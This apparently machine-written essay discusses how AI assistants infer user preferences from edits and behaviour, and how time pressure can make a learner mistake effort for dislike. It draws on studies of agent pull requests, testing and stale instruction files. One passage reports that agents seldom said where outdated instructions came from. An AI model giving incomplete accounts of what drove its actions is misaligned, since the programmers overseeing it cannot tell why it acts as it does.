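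Edits contain more information than clicks because they show what the user wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that learns from users' corrections to its drafts. The paper measures a draft's faults by how much the user changes, so an unedited draft counts as faultless. Suppose a clumsy sentence bothers a user by 2 units, and fixing it takes 1 unit of effort on a quiet day but 4 just before a meeting. The user will fix it on the quiet day but not before the meeting, when the learner will record the draft as faultless.

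Misra and colleagues compare three ways of learning from edits, and hurry would affect each one differently. One trains the assistant to imitate the final text, so it would copy the clumsy sentence. Another predicts how much editing a draft will need, so it would learn that the sentence needs none. The third learns only that the user prefers the edited version to the original, so it learns nothing from an untouched draft and avoids the mistake. It can also use partial corrections, since a half-fixed draft is better than the original. Combining methods worked best in their tests, but the users were simulated, so the tests can't show how often real people leave faults uncorrected.

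Other researchers have started to separate what users do from the circumstances in which they do it. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) assigns a higher checking cost to longer answers, from a quarter to four times that of a typical answer. The paper bases this cost on an assumption about length, without measuring anyone's effort. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses senior engineers' recorded work with a coding assistant, and labels whether each reply approved of the assistant's work and, separately, whether that judgement was fair. A complaint made after the assistant has followed instructions correctly would count as negative but unreasonable. A further label for whether the engineer had time to look at the work would similarly help a learner interpret approval.

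Learning from corrections seems to help with later tasks, though the measured gains are small. After the system in *TellOnce* (2026) learned from 60 programming tasks with a simulated user, its first attempts at 49 new tasks scored 38.2 instead of 36.4 with one model and 38.6 instead of 37.0 with another.

### Shortcuts in code

A coding assistant that learns from recorded work might also pick up programmers' shortcuts, such as skipping tests or copying a fix instead of reusing existing code. Much of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base that other developers can review before merging.

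*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which AI agents had changed code that tests could cover. Developers merged 77% of the 50.4% that included no test changes, compared with 62% of those that did. A learner that treated merging as approval would infer that developers prefer changes without tests, even though those changes may have been smaller and easier to approve, or may have needed no new tests.

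*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 projects. Overall, agent-supported and human-authored pull requests changed tests about equally often (60.1% and 59.4%). Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent's support. In a project where people working alone change tests 59% of the time, this would mean about 70% with an agent. These results don't suggest that agents simply copy human programmers' habit of skipping tests.

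If developers include more tests when an agent makes them easier to write, effort may have been part of the reason they skipped tests before. However, agents may add tests without being asked, and developers may choose agents for work that needs more testing. Agent-supported pull requests also modified and deleted existing tests less often, and modifying or deleting a test usually requires understanding what it is for.

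More tests don't always mean better testing. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to use mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real parts of a program. Tests with mocks can be easier to write, but they may miss failures that occur when the real parts work together.

Agents also neglect existing code as a job goes on. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents read 83.6% of the relevant code on the first of a series of requests but only 35.4% by the fifth. Reviewers may not discourage the resulting duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that reviewers reacted neutrally or positively to AI-written changes that repeated existing logic, so training a learner on those reactions would do little to reduce the duplication.

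Many changes may get no human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews only by other agents. People may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment, but a learner can't distinguish silent approval from no review.

A shortcut can also outlast its reason if someone writes it down. Many programmers keep a file of standing instructions for their agent. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found that agents almost always used an outdated test command from such a file, and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. When the researchers deleted the outdated command, agents used the old path in only 1 of 80 runs. Agents said where they got the outdated information in only 2 of 133 runs, so a programmer who once wrote "skip the slow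 tests" might not realise that the line still affects the agent.

None of these coding studies isolates time pressure as the cause of a learned shortcut. To do that, researchers could give programmers the same tasks with and without a deadline, train one model on each set of work, and compare how often the two models skip tests when they have plenty of time.

### Skipping tests before a deadline

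Suppose a programmer's tests take 20 minutes to run. Knowing the results is worth 3 to the programmer, and waiting subtracts 1 in a normal week but 5 in the week before a release. If they choose by softmax at temperature 1, they run the tests 88% of the time in a normal week and 12% of the time in the week before the release.

An assistant starts working with a programmer in the week before a release. Its naive learner sees the programmer run the tests 12% of the time, for log-odds of −2, and infers that the tests are worth −2 to them. The assistant saves a note that this user doesn't want tests. After the release, it gains access to a spare computer where it can run the tests in the background without making the programmer wait. It still doesn't run them, because it recorded the programmer's reluctance to wait as a dislike of testing.

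A learner that accounts for effort and convenience would allow for several explanations. The programmer might value the tests but be short of time, might not care about them, or might dislike them because they often raise false alarms. The table starts with these three explanations as equally likely and shows the probability the learner should assign to each if the programmer accepts an offer of tests that take none of their time.

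| Value of tests | Cost before the release | Chance of accepting free tests | Probability after one acceptance | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 95% | 61% | 87% |
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 32% | 13% |
| −2 | 0 | 12% | 8% | 0.2% |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour before the release. The offer makes it possible to tell them apart because it removes the cost, as the ride does in the three-state example.

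The assistant should make the offer after the release, when the programmer has time to consider it. It could ask whether to run the tests in the background from now on and interrupt only when one fails, with neither answer preselected. The assistant could also run the tests a few times as a trial and see whether the programmer fixes the problems the tests find. This may be more informative than asking for reasons, because people in the email study were bad at identifying what drove their own choices.

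Even with free tests, the programmer has to read the failures and decide which ones matter. If many are false alarms, they may turn the tests off even though they care about finding bugs. The assistant could check each failure by rerunning the test before reporting it. If the programmer still declined tests whose results were quick to read and rarely wrong, that would be good evidence that they didn't want tests for this project.

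The deadline may also have changed what the tests were worth. If the release was a demonstration that the programmer planned to throw away, skipping the tests was sensible even if they would have taken no time or effort. The assistant should therefore record the circumstances along with the choice, noting that the programmer skipped a 20-minute test run two hours before a demonstration. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that keeps notes of this kind. Its instructions are to summarise a user's edit and the relevant background, such as when the change happened, without inferring motives. A later version of the assistant could then reconsider the note when the tests became faster or the project became permanent.
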